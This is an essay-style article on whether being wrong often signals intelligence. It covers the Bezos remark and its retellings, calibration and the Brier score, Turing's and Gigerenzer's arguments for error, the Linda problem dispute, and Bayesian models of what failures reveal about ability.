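# Whether being wrong often in a field can be a sign of intelligence

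## What it means to be wrong often, and how judgement is scored

Psychologists, philosophers of science and forecasting researchers have all asked whether frequent error can be a sign of intelligence. People usually assume it cannot. Patients trust a doctor less after several misdiagnoses, and an investor whose predictions keep failing loses clients. The opposing view is that a person who has often been wrong in a field may be more intelligent for it, because intelligence includes tolerating error, learning from it and judging uncertainty. A popular version of this view is attributed to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, but his actual remark was different.

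### The Bezos remark and its retellings

In 2012 Jeff Bezos answered questions from staff at the software company 37signals. According to Jason Fried's post on the company's blog, *Some advice from Jeff Bezos*, he said that people who are right a lot of the time often change their minds. He said the smartest people he knew kept going back to problems they thought they had already solved, while people who are wrong a lot obsess over details that support only one point of view.

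Six years later, Jessica Stillman retold the story in a column for the business magazine *Inc.* Its title, according to The CEO Magazine's *Jeff Bezos*, promised the "Number 1 Sign of High Intelligence". The Spanish-language site Emprendedores News credits her with a text that also appears, unsigned, in We Are Literate's *A Sign of High Intelligence* (2018), which states that "Smart people are actually wrong a lot." The column cites research on intellectual humility in support, but that research concerns people who are willing to consider that they are wrong, which doesn't require being wrong especially often. McMahon's *Jeff Bezos Says This Is The Number 1 Sign Of High Intelligence* (2018) dropped the qualification and gave the top sign as "someone who often gets things wrong". According to Sunwords' *Look for this one trait in your smartest employees* (2022), Bezos was hiring for a tendency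 to be wrong.

Unlike some accounts, Business Insider's *There's one clear sign Jeff Bezos looks for* kept to the point about changing one's mind, and added that success at Amazon still depends on being right. In one of its leadership principles, titled "Are Right, A Lot", Amazon asks leaders to have strong judgement and to work at disproving their own beliefs.

Changing one's mind and being wrong are connected, which may be why people easily confuse them. Anyone who switches from an opinion to its opposite was wrong either before or after the switch, so people who often reverse themselves have certainly been wrong. But a colleague who started with the same false opinion and kept it is still wrong. If observers count only the errors that people admit, the person who revises will look more error-prone than the one who doesn't. Many changes of mind also involve no error. Someone who thought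 an event 60% likely and, after reading some news, now thinks it 75% likely may have been reasonable both times.

### Four claims that the slogan runs together

"Smart people are wrong a lot" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Calling frequent error a sign of intelligence can mean that any intelligent mind must make mistakes. Anyone who draws conclusions from incomplete information will sometimes draw false ones, however good their reasoning. This claim is about minds in general and does not rank one person's intelligence above another's.

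The claim can mean that making mistakes helps people learn. In this sense, a person who makes a mistake and finds out about it ends up knowing more, or performing better, than they would have without the mistake. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires comparing learners who made mistakes with similar learners who did not.

The stronger claim in the retellings is that a record of errors is evidence of ability. If that is right, learning only that a stranger has often been wrong about economics should raise our opinion of them as an economist.

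Bezos's remarks at 37signals are closer to the claim that a good response to error is evidence of ability. His Amazon shareholder letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, makes the practical case for it. He writes that most decisions should be made with around 70% of the information one would like to have, because waiting for 90% is usually too slow. Deciding that early produces some bad decisions, so people must quickly recognise and correct them, which makes being wrong less harmful than one might expect.

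Support for one of these claims is not necessarily support for another. If everyone makes mistakes, having made one does not show how able a person is. If people learn from mistakes, someone who has made many may know more than they would have without them, but still less than someone who needed fewer. Responding well to a mistake requires having made one, but a person can show that response after a single mistake.

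### Intelligence, expertise and judgement

The word "smart" is just as imprecise. Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean what intelligence tests measure, which is performance on a variety of reasoning, verbal and memory tasks relative to other people of the same age. Expertise is reliably superior performance in one field, such as radiology or chess, and depends on knowledge that is of little use elsewhere. Good judgement under uncertainty is the ability to put the right amount of confidence in claims that nobody can yet settle.

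Knowledge and judgement can be scored separately on the same set of questions. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on how well people assess probabilities, describes questions of this type: is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur? The subject picks an answer and then states the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it is correct. Over many such questions, the share of correct answers measures knowledge, while the match between that share and the stated probabilities measures one aspect of judgement, called calibration. A student who knows almost nothing about the topic can be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% throughout, while a professor who gets 80% of the questions right but claims to be certain of every answer is poorly calibrated.

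So a person's errors in a field most directly reflect their knowledge of that field and their judgement about it. Drawing conclusions from these about intelligence, as psychologists use the term, requires separate evidence.

### Four kinds of error

Some errors are false beliefs, such as thinking that absinthe is a precious stone. Others are slips, in which someone knows the right action and intends to do it but carries it out wrongly, as when a nurse types an extra zero in a dose. Slips can be disastrous, but they reveal more about attention and working conditions than about understanding.

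A failed attempt need not involve any false belief. Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, also by Bezos, gives the example of a bet with a 10% chance of paying a hundred times the stake. On average it returns ten times the stake (0.1 × 100), so a company that can afford the losses should take it every time, even though it will be "wrong nine times out of ten". A manager who puts the chance at 10%, places the bet and loses has believed nothing untrue. Two of Amazon's own ventures, Auctions and zShops, failed in this way before the company launched Marketplace, through which outside sellers accounted for close to half of the units sold on Amazon by 2015. When Bezos told an audience "you will be wrong a lot", in a talk that GeekWire (2016) reported, he was speaking of experiments like these. In the same talk he repeated that people who are right a lot try hard to disprove their most deeply held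 convictions.

A person's hit rate, the share of their attempts that succeed, is therefore a poor guide to their judgement without the odds and payoffs. A 10% hit rate would be alarming in a surgeon, but it is what we would expect from someone with good judgement who makes bets like the one in the letter.

A missed forecast is the hardest kind to classify. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the miss does not by itself invalidate the forecast, according to Lichtenstein and colleagues. But if a judge gives 70% to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, they say, something is clearly wrong with the judge. One can fault a probability only as a member of a group, so the study of judgement depends on the track record, which is the list of a person's past claims or attempts in a field and how each turned out.

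### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About 70% of a calibrated person's 70% claims come true, as do about 20% of their 20% claims and 95% of their 95% claims. Someone is overconfident if only 70% of their 80% claims come true, and underconfident if 95% do. In *Well-calibrated probabilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that the aim is "not to perfectly predict everything" but to be as certain as one's information warrants. A calibrated person is therefore wrong at a predictable rate, including about 30% of the time on 70% claims, and would be underconfident if all of those claims came true.

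Calibration has a weakness as a measure, since it is possible to achieve it without any insight. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is calibrated and tells nobody anything. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that takes account of more than this. In its common modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over *n* forecasts:

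Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 1, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the original version, which adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Some forecasting tournaments still use that scale.

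Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q), which depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The other part, (p − q)², falls to zero only if *p* equals *q*. Brier warned that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones, without the skill to back them, "is fooling nobody but himself".

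Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast the same ten events, and seven of them happen. Anna gave every event 70%, and Ben gave every event 100%. Anna's squared gap is 0.3² = 0.09 for each event that happened and 0.7² = 0.49 for each that did not, so her score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. Ben's gap is 0 seven times and 1 three times, so he gets a worse score of 0.30. Both expected all ten events and were "wrong" three times, but only Anna was calibrated, because the events she gave 70% happened 70% of the time.

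The difference of 0.09 has an exact source. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the version for yes-or-no events:

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the calibration penalty, we group forecasts by stated probability, square the gap between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened, and average over all the forecasts. Resolution measures how far the groups' shares differ from the overall share, so it is higher for a person who can tell likelier events from less likely ones. Uncertainty is the overall share of events that happened times the share that didn't, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. (*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives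 the formula in a few lines of algebra.) Neither Anna nor Ben separated likelier events from less likely ones, so both have a resolution of zero. Ben's penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, which added to the uncertainty of 0.21 gives his score of 0.30.

Two more forecasters, Clara and David, illustrate the other parts. Clara gave an 80% chance to five events, four of which happened, and 60% to the other five, three of which happened. David gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that did not.

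| Forecaster | Misses | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Clara | 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| David | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Clara missed as often as Anna and Ben but has a better score than either. David has by far the best score, even though he was a little too cautious, which made his calibration slightly worse than Anna's. So a low Brier score does not prove good calibration. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) finds that confusing the two is common in clinical research.

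Hoessly's other warnings bear more directly on people who are wrong often, and one concerns the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster who knows the exact chance of every event will average 0.25 on events that are truly 50-50, and 0.09 on events with a true chance of 10%. Saying 20% when the true chance is 10% worsens the expected score by only 0.01, whereas a rise in the true chance from 10% to 20% worsens it by 0.07, even for a forecaster who tracks the change perfectly. The choice of questions can easily matter more than the forecaster's skill, so an excellent forecaster in an unpredictable field can score worse than a mediocre one in a predictable field. Scores are comparable only between people who faced the same questions.

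The other warning is that luck affects scores. Hoessly simulated sets of 300 forecasts in which the stated probabilities were exactly right, and most scores fell between 0.144 and 0.19. When he shifted each probability at random by up to 20 percentage points, most fell between 0.156 and 0.203, so the two ranges largely overlap. Ten forecasts, as in the example, are much weaker evidence. If a calibrated person gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time. Ben's case is an exception because a single failure refutes a claim of certainty.

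### When an error counts as evidence

The likelihood ratio is the standard way to state whether a record of errors is a sign of ability. It is the probability of that record if the person is able, divided by its probability if they are not. Multiplying the prior odds that the person is able by this ratio gives the new odds. The record is evidence of ability if the ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and uninformative if the ratio is exactly 1.

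Suppose that able people in some field miss 30% of the time and less able people 40%. A single miss is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 times as likely to come from an able person as from a less able one. If the odds were even beforehand, the chance that the person is able falls only from 50% to about 43%. If forecasts are independent, a record of three misses in ten is about 1.24 times as likely to come from an able person, which is mild evidence of ability. Five misses in ten are about 0.51 times as likely, which is evidence against it. Each miss lowers the odds that the person is able, but in the first record the seven hits more than make up for the three misses.

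Errors are evidence of intelligence only if intelligent people make more of them than less intelligent people do. Intelligent people might, since they may choose harder questions or try more things. But this needs evidence, and the fact that everybody makes mistakes doesn't provide it.

The remark that Fried reported does better by this standard because it covers both people who are right a lot, who revise their views, and people who are wrong a lot, who cling to one side. Bezos has kept to this view. According to Amazon's account of a 2019 conference talk, he added that people who are right a lot change their minds even without new data, because they keep reanalysing what they already have. These are his impressions of people he has worked with. He gave no figures for how often either group changes its mind, though forecasting tournaments have since produced some.

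## Arguments that an intelligent mind must make errors

Bezos was describing people he had met. Defenders of the more general claim that every intelligent mind must make mistakes mostly base it on what reasoning involves. One of the earliest modern versions of the argument is about machines and starts from a theorem.

### Turing's plea for fair play

In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a planned electronic computer to the London Mathematical Society and addressed an objection to the idea that such a machine could be intelligent. In the 1930s, Turing and other logicians had shown that for certain systems of logic, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built for this task must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a human mathematician who got stuck would look for new methods of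 proof and should eventually reach a decision.

A related result helps show where the limit comes from. Suppose an engineer builds a checker that reads any computer program and reports whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. A second engineer writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker reports. If the checker reports that the program will stop, for example, the program runs for ever. Any report the checker gives about this program is therefore false, so it can avoid error only by giving no report.

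Turing replied that critics should show the machine "fair play". His argument has four steps:

1. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must leave some of these questions unanswered.
2. A good mathematician would not leave them there, but would try new methods.
3. New methods sometimes lead to blunders. We tend to excuse these in a mathematician and allow another try, and we could build a machine that also gives an occasional wrong answer.
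4. So "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

He added that the theorems set no limit on how intelligent a machine might be if it made no pretence of infallibility.

Only the first step of the argument is a theorem, and it is narrower than the conclusion. It shows that no machine can always answer and never be wrong. A machine that stays silent whenever it has no proof is never wrong, and it might still prove many difficult things. Turing came close to granting this in a talk from about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that a machine that works forever on a formula it can neither prove nor disprove is not very different from the mathematicians who had by then spent hundreds of years on Fermat's last theorem.

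The second step assumes that people can answer questions that the machine cannot. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes the logician Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorem started the discussion, as saying that his results alone do not show this. Gödel said one must also assume that the human mind can settle every question about numbers. Turing similarly wrote in 1950 that people had stated, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits.

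Copeland finds a second reply in a letter Turing wrote in about 1940. Turing imagined different machines, each allowing a different set of proofs, so that a mathematician could get closer to the whole truth by choosing a suitable one. This reply doesn't depend on mistakes, because none of the machines has to give a wrong answer. The risk comes when the mathematician chooses the next machine, a choice Turing attributed to intuition.

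The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step, the link between new methods and mistakes. In the 1951 talk, Turing called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on an entirely new method. He thought it well known that the most reliable people don't usually find really new methods. Records of people's work could confirm or refute that claim, but he offered none.

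Turing gave an example in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*. According to a well-known story, a teacher asked the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, then a child, to add up a series such as 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54. Gauss saw that the steps were equal and at once wrote down 483. Turing imagined a teacher who sets several similar sums, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199, where the ninth number is 112 instead of the expected 111. Gauss might miss the change and use his shortcut, which gives 1,887 when the true total is 1,888. Less intelligent children, adding the numbers one at a time, would be unlikely to make that mistake.

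This error is evidence of ability, but only because of its exact form. An answer too low by one shows that the child knew the shortcut. A teacher who learned only that Gauss got the sum wrong could not tell his mistake from that of a child who lost count halfway.

Turing didn't think errors were valuable in themselves. In the 1951 talk he described a machine that eventually produces every possible statement. It would state every truth, but it would state falsehoods about as often, so its verdicts would be "quite worthless". He expected an intelligent machine to make true statements more often. He also thought a machine would be recognizable as one if it kept making the same sort of mistake and couldn't be corrected by argument.

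### Gigerenzer's good errors

In *I Think, Therefore I Err*, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2005) makes the corresponding case for people. He begins with a three-year-old who says "I gived" instead of "I gave". She can't know in advance which verbs are irregular, but most are regular, so her best bet is to add the regular ending until she learns otherwise. If she used only the forms she had already heard, she would learn the language very slowly. Gigerenzer calls this a good error, which he defines as one that a person is better off making because it helps them reach a goal faster or reach it at all.

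Gigerenzer's second example comes from vision. Some drawings of shaded discs look like bumps and others like hollows, and they swap when the page is turned upside down. The page is flat, so both impressions are false. He cites experiments by Kleffner and Ramachandran (1992), who varied the shading and the position of the light and concluded that the brain assumes a single light source shining from above. Under that assumption, a disc shaded at the top must be hollow. The assumption held for most of human history, when the sun and the moon were the only lights, and it still mostly holds under street lamps.

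The child makes her bet so that it can be corrected, and one day she says "gave", whereas the bumps remain even when the viewer knows the page is flat. Gigerenzer thinks an intelligent mind needs both kinds of bet, because the eye never supplies enough information to settle what is out there. A visual system that passed on only what the eye receives would make no such errors, but it would be unable to generalise and would swamp the mind with detail. He concludes that a system must make good errors to be intelligent.

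Gigerenzer takes the case of a man named Shereshevski as a sign that forgetting serves a purpose. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria found that Shereshevski could repeat lists of 70 words or numbers after hearing them once, while ordinary people manage about seven items. He could still recite one of Luria's lists about 15 years later. But he could not summarise a story that he knew word for word, and he had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing. This single case can't show that his memory caused his other difficulties, but it does show that near-perfect recall doesn't guarantee understanding.

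Some of the items on Gigerenzer's list only look like errors. Baseball players running to catch a high ball sometimes trot instead of sprinting, often run in an arc, and are poor at predicting where the ball will land. Coaches have scolded players for trotting. But experienced players watch the ball and adjust their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. This rule of thumb brings them to the right place without any prediction. The trotting and the arc are part of the method, and observers who saw them as mistakes misunderstood the task.

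An error such as "gived" can result from a good policy without being good in itself. Suppose a child needs the past tense of 100 verbs that she has never heard in that tense, and 95 of them are regular. If she always adds the regular ending, she gets 95 right and 5 wrong. If she waits until she has heard each past tense, she gets none wrong but can't use any of them in the meantime. The first policy is clearly better, even though it produces five errors. A second child who uses the same rule but has already heard the five irregular forms makes no errors and is better off still. An intelligent learner therefore has to be willing to risk errors, but how many she makes depends on what she already knows, and the number falls as she learns.

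### The dispute over Linda

Some apparent errors may not be errors. Gigerenzer's main example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement?

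About 85% of undergraduates chose the second answer, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to representativeness, a mental shortcut in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

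Gigerenzer argues that the students were answering a different question. In everyday English, "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence", and listeners usually assume that a speaker has a reason for telling them things. The description of Linda isn't needed to work out the mathematical answer, so a student who assumes it matters will take the question to be about plausibility, and it is quite plausible that the woman described is a feminist.

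Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested this reading on 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The researchers then asked the students to explain the word "probability", as used in the problem, to an imaginary person who did not know it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical explanation. These results fit the theory, though the sample is small and the students may partly have been justifying the answer they had just given.

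If the word "probable" causes the error in the Linda problem, replacing it should help, and it does. Researchers can instead describe 100 people like Linda and ask how many are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement. Gigerenzer (1996) reports in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that this reduces the share of people who rank the narrower category above the broader one from about 85% to 20% or less. In one of Hertwig's experiments with him, he reports, every participant answered correctly. He adds that children manage a similar task. Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget showed children 16 flowers, 8 of which were primulas, and asked whether there were more flowers or more primulas. Among the eight-year-olds, 82% answered correctly.

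Kahneman and Tversky had themselves reported the effect of asking "how many" in 1983, and in 1996 they replied with a different explanation for it. They argued that a person who estimates numbers for both descriptions side by side can easily notice that one group contains the other. To remove that clue, they gave the two descriptions to different people. The average estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" was then higher than the one for "bank tellers", even though the question was about numbers. Gigerenzer objected that nobody in such an experiment contradicts themselves, since each person judges only one description.

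His colleague Ralph Hertwig also objected that "and" can refer to everyone in either group, as in "We invited friends and colleagues". Some people might therefore read "bank tellers and active feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists, which would be a larger group than bank tellers alone. In an unpublished study, he asked separate groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit each description. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

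Hertwig and Kahneman ran the next experiments together, with a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three of them. Each participant judged only one of the descriptions, and the most important wording was "bank tellers and are feminists", which can hardly mean the two groups added together. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. The experiments also differed in how many unrelated "filler" groups, such as high school teachers, participants had to estimate. The table gives the average number of women, out of 100 like Linda, that people assigned to each group.

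| Wording | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |

Kahneman was right about the first and third experiments, where "and are" produced the effect as strongly as "and", but Hertwig was right about the second, where the effect disappeared. Neither had expected the fillers to matter so much. Kahneman called the second result "a complete surprise" and suggested that people think more analytically when they have just one phrase to judge. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but left the estimate for "and are" almost unchanged, so the choice of fillers could make the effect appear or disappear. Hertwig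 accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override representativeness.

A later replication favours Kahneman on the main point. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison of "and" with "and are" in a sample of 1,032 people. They found the effect again for Linda, and found no support for the idea that ambiguity causes it. They found no effect for James, a second character from the original study, so FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

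Gigerenzer's reading of the Linda problem does little to support the claim that intelligent minds must err. If the students understood "probable" as "plausible", the people who marked them wrong made the error, not the students. The explanation by representativeness fits his own theory of good errors better. Judging by resemblance is quick and often works, but it fails in the Linda problem, much as the assumption that light comes from overhead fails on a printed page. His reading does show that what gets recorded as an error depends on who is judging, so we need to check that someone's mistakes were mistakes before we ask whether they are a sign of intelligence.

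### The two aims of a thinker

Turing and Gigerenzer treat errors as something a mind accepts in order to gain something else. The American psychologist and philosopher William James had already asked how much error is worth accepting. In his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896), he said that a thinker aims both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. These aims can conflict, because someone who believes nothing avoids every error but misses every truth, while someone who believes everything accepts all the falsehoods along with the truths.

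James was answering the mathematician William Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a single wound. He thought we should take our errors more lightly, since we are certain to make some however careful we are. But he defended believing ahead of the evidence only when a person faces a choice that they can't avoid or postpone, that matters a great deal, and that the evidence can't settle. In most scientific questions, he wrote, we can wait.

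A little algebra makes the trade exact. Let a true belief be worth *T*, let a false one cost *E*, and let suspending judgement be worth nothing. If the probability that a claim is true is *p*, believing it has an expected value of pT − (1 − p)E. This is above zero when

p > E / (T + E)

Someone who minds a false belief as much as they value a true one should believe anything more than 50% likely. If they mind false beliefs nine times as much, they should believe only what is more than 90% likely.

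Suppose two people with identical knowledge consider the same 100 claims. Half of the claims are 60% likely to be true and half are 95% likely, and both people know this. The first has the 50% threshold and believes all 100, so she can expect about 77.5 truths and 22.5 errors. The second has the 90% threshold and believes only the 50 safer claims, so he can expect 47.5 truths and 2.5 errors. She can expect nine times as many errors as he can, although neither knows more or reasons better.

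The difference comes entirely from how much each of them minds being wrong. James himself held that the weight we give to the two aims expresses our feelings, not our intellect. His argument implies that people who make many errors need not be stupid, but not that they are cleverer than people who make few. It also applies mainly to beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't. A forecaster who can say "60%" doesn't have to choose between believing the claim and staying silent, and she gets her best expected Brier score by giving the probability she actually believes.

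### Popper's bold conjectures

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that scientists should not be content with safe beliefs, even true ones. He explained why in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) with an example about the weather. Joining the statements "It will rain on Friday" and "It will be fine on Saturday" with "and" produces a statement that is more informative than either part. The joint statement is also less probable, or at least no more probable, because it is false if either part is false. If each part has a 50% chance of being true and the two are independent, the joint statement has a 25% chance. This is the rule that people break in the Linda problem. Popper concluded from it that a scientist who wants informative theories can't also want the most probable ones, because a theory that makes more claims has more ways to be wrong.

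Popper argued that science aims at theories that make many claims about the world. Such theories rule out many possible observations, so they are likely to turn out false somewhere. He thought scientists should propose them anyway, test them as severely as they can, and drop the ones that fail. His favourite example of boldness was Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a definite amount. Measurements made during the solar eclipse of 1919 could have refuted the theory, but they agreed with it.

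An easy objection is that anyone can be bold. "The moon will turn green on Tuesday" is an extremely improbable statement and a worthless one. Popper had an answer to this, because he required a new theory to solve a problem, to explain what the old theory explained, and to make new predictions that scientists can test. He also required something that admirers of failure tend to leave out: some of the new predictions must succeed. An unbroken series of refuted theories, he wrote, would soon leave scientists "bewildered and helpless", with no idea which part of each theory was to blame. (His colleague Imre Lakatos was more patient and let scientists keep a theory through many refutations as long as it went on predicting new facts.)

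Popper would not have admired a scientist merely for being wrong a lot. A refuted bold theory deserves more credit than a refuted timid one, because it was riskier and its failure rules out more. But the credit depends on what the theory said, how the scientist tested it, and whether they gave it up once it was refuted, and a count of refutations measures none of these.

### Mistakes as the means of learning

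The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further than Popper in praising error. In his essay *How to Make Mistakes* (1995), which he reworked for his book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he calls mistakes the only opportunity for learning something truly new. He compares them to copying errors in genes, as Gigerenzer also does. Such errors are nearly always harmful or useless, but without them natural selection would have nothing to select from, and no new species could arise.

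Dennett's claim that mistakes are the only way to learn is too strong if it covers all learning. A three-year-old can learn "gave" by hearing her father say it, and most of what anyone knows about history or chemistry came from other people. The claim is more plausible for discoveries, where nobody has the answer yet and someone has to try things. But even then, the discovery comes from trying things, and a lucky or well-informed researcher may succeed on the first attempt. Evolution is similar, since natural selection keeps the mutations that turn out to work.

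Most of Dennett's advice is about what to do after a mistake. He tells readers not to hide their mistakes, especially from themselves, and to study them closely to find out what went wrong. People who can't bear to look at their errors will repeat them. His position is closer to the view that responding well to error is a sign of ability than to the view that error itself is.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had named this general attitude fallibilism in the late nineteenth century. A fallibilist holds that we can never be absolutely certain of anything, so any of our beliefs might need correcting. Peirce was also very confident that inquiry leads to knowledge. Being a fallibilist doesn't require being wrong often. A chemist can admit that any line in her notebook might contain an error, even if every line is correct. Nor does being wrong often make someone a fallibilist,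 since a person who has been wrong a hundred times may still be quite sure of the next claim.

### From some errors to more errors

Even if all these arguments succeed and every intelligent mind makes some errors, it doesn't follow that a mind that makes more errors is more intelligent. Every good surgeon who operates for long enough loses patients, because some are too ill to save, but that is no reason to choose the surgeon who has lost the most. The arguments imply a minimum number of errors above zero, and most people make far more than any such minimum, for reasons that include ignorance, haste and wishful thinking.

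Gigerenzer distinguishes good errors from blunders. His examples of blunders include a group of British experts who dismissed the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Counting only good errors as a possible sign of intelligence would require more information than a list of someone's errors, because the list doesn't show which kind each error is.

Children asked to add 1/2 and 1/3 often answer 2/5, because they add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. Like a child who says "gived" instead of "gave", they are extending a rule that works elsewhere to a new case. But adding the regular ending gives the right past tense for most English verbs, while adding tops and bottoms always gives the wrong sum for positive fractions, because the result lies between the two fractions and the true sum is larger than either. We can call "gived" a good error only because we know about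 all the verbs that the same child got right using the same rule.

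## Formal models of what errors reveal about ability

Employers and voters usually know less about the mistakes they judge than we know about a child's "gived". Economists and management researchers have modelled what such observers should conclude from an error. In these models, an error can be evidence of high or low ability, depending on what else the observer knows.

### Errors when people choose their own problems

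Suppose that the researchers in some field can work on easy problems or hard ones. Able researchers fail at 5% of the easy problems they try and 60% of the hard ones. Weaker researchers fail at 20% and 90%, so they do worse on both kinds. But able researchers choose a hard problem 80% of the time, and weaker ones only 10% of the time. Their overall failure rates are:

Able: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%

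Weaker: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%

If an observer hears that a researcher has failed, but not at what, the likelihood ratio is 0.49/0.27, or about 1.8, so the failure is evidence of ability. An initial 50% chance that the researcher is able would rise to 64%. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better in every category but worse overall because more of its cases fall in the difficult category.

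So a record of errors can be a sign of ability, but only if the observer does not know how hard the problems were. The table shows what an observer should conclude from different kinds of information.

| What the observer learns | Able | Weaker | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, difficulty unknown | 49% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Chose a hard problem | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Chose a hard problem and failed | 48% | 9% | 5.3 |
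| Chose a hard problem and solved it | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Chose an easy problem and failed | 1% | 18% | 0.06 |
| Chose an easy problem and solved it | 19% | 72% | 0.26 |

Choosing a hard problem has a ratio of 8. Once the observer knows that the problem is hard, failing at it has a ratio of 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. Multiplying the two gives 5.3. All the evidence in the researcher's favor comes from the choice of problem, and the failure reduces it by a third. Failing at a hard problem is still much stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one, but solving the hard problem would have been six times as strong as failing at it.

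The effect also depends on how much the two groups' choices differ. With these failure rates, able researchers fail more often than weaker ones only if they choose hard problems more than 40% of the time. The effect disappears if a manager assigns everyone the same mix of problems. When half are easy and half are hard, able researchers fail 32.5% of the time and weaker ones 55%, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.59. Mistakes in an exam count against a student for the same reason, since everyone answers the same questions.

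The example also assumes that weaker researchers know their limits. Taken literally, it implies that ten failures in ten attempts are almost 400 times as likely to come from an able researcher, which is absurd. Suppose instead that half of the weaker researchers overestimate themselves and choose hard problems 80% of the time, just as able ones do. This half fails 76% of the time, which brings the average for all weaker researchers to 51.5%. A single failure now has a ratio of 0.95, so it counts very slightly against ability. The ratio for choosing a hard problem falls from 8 to 1.8. Ten failures in ten attempts are now about 40 times as likely to come from a weaker researcher.

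The argument needs evidence that able people choose harder problems and that few others do. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) has some data on the first point, from biomedicine and chemistry. It classifies articles by the links they make between chemicals, some of which are new to the literature and so riskier to pursue. Winners of 137 prizes used the rare, risky strategies more often than the typical author, and these strategies were also more common in the most cited articles.

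But the group of prizewinners leaves out scientists who took the same risks and failed, so the comparison can't show whether risk-takers are more able than their colleagues or how often they fail. Able people might also have more failures simply because they attempt more, as the psychologist Dean Simonton's equal-odds rule would imply.

### Questions that nobody could have answered

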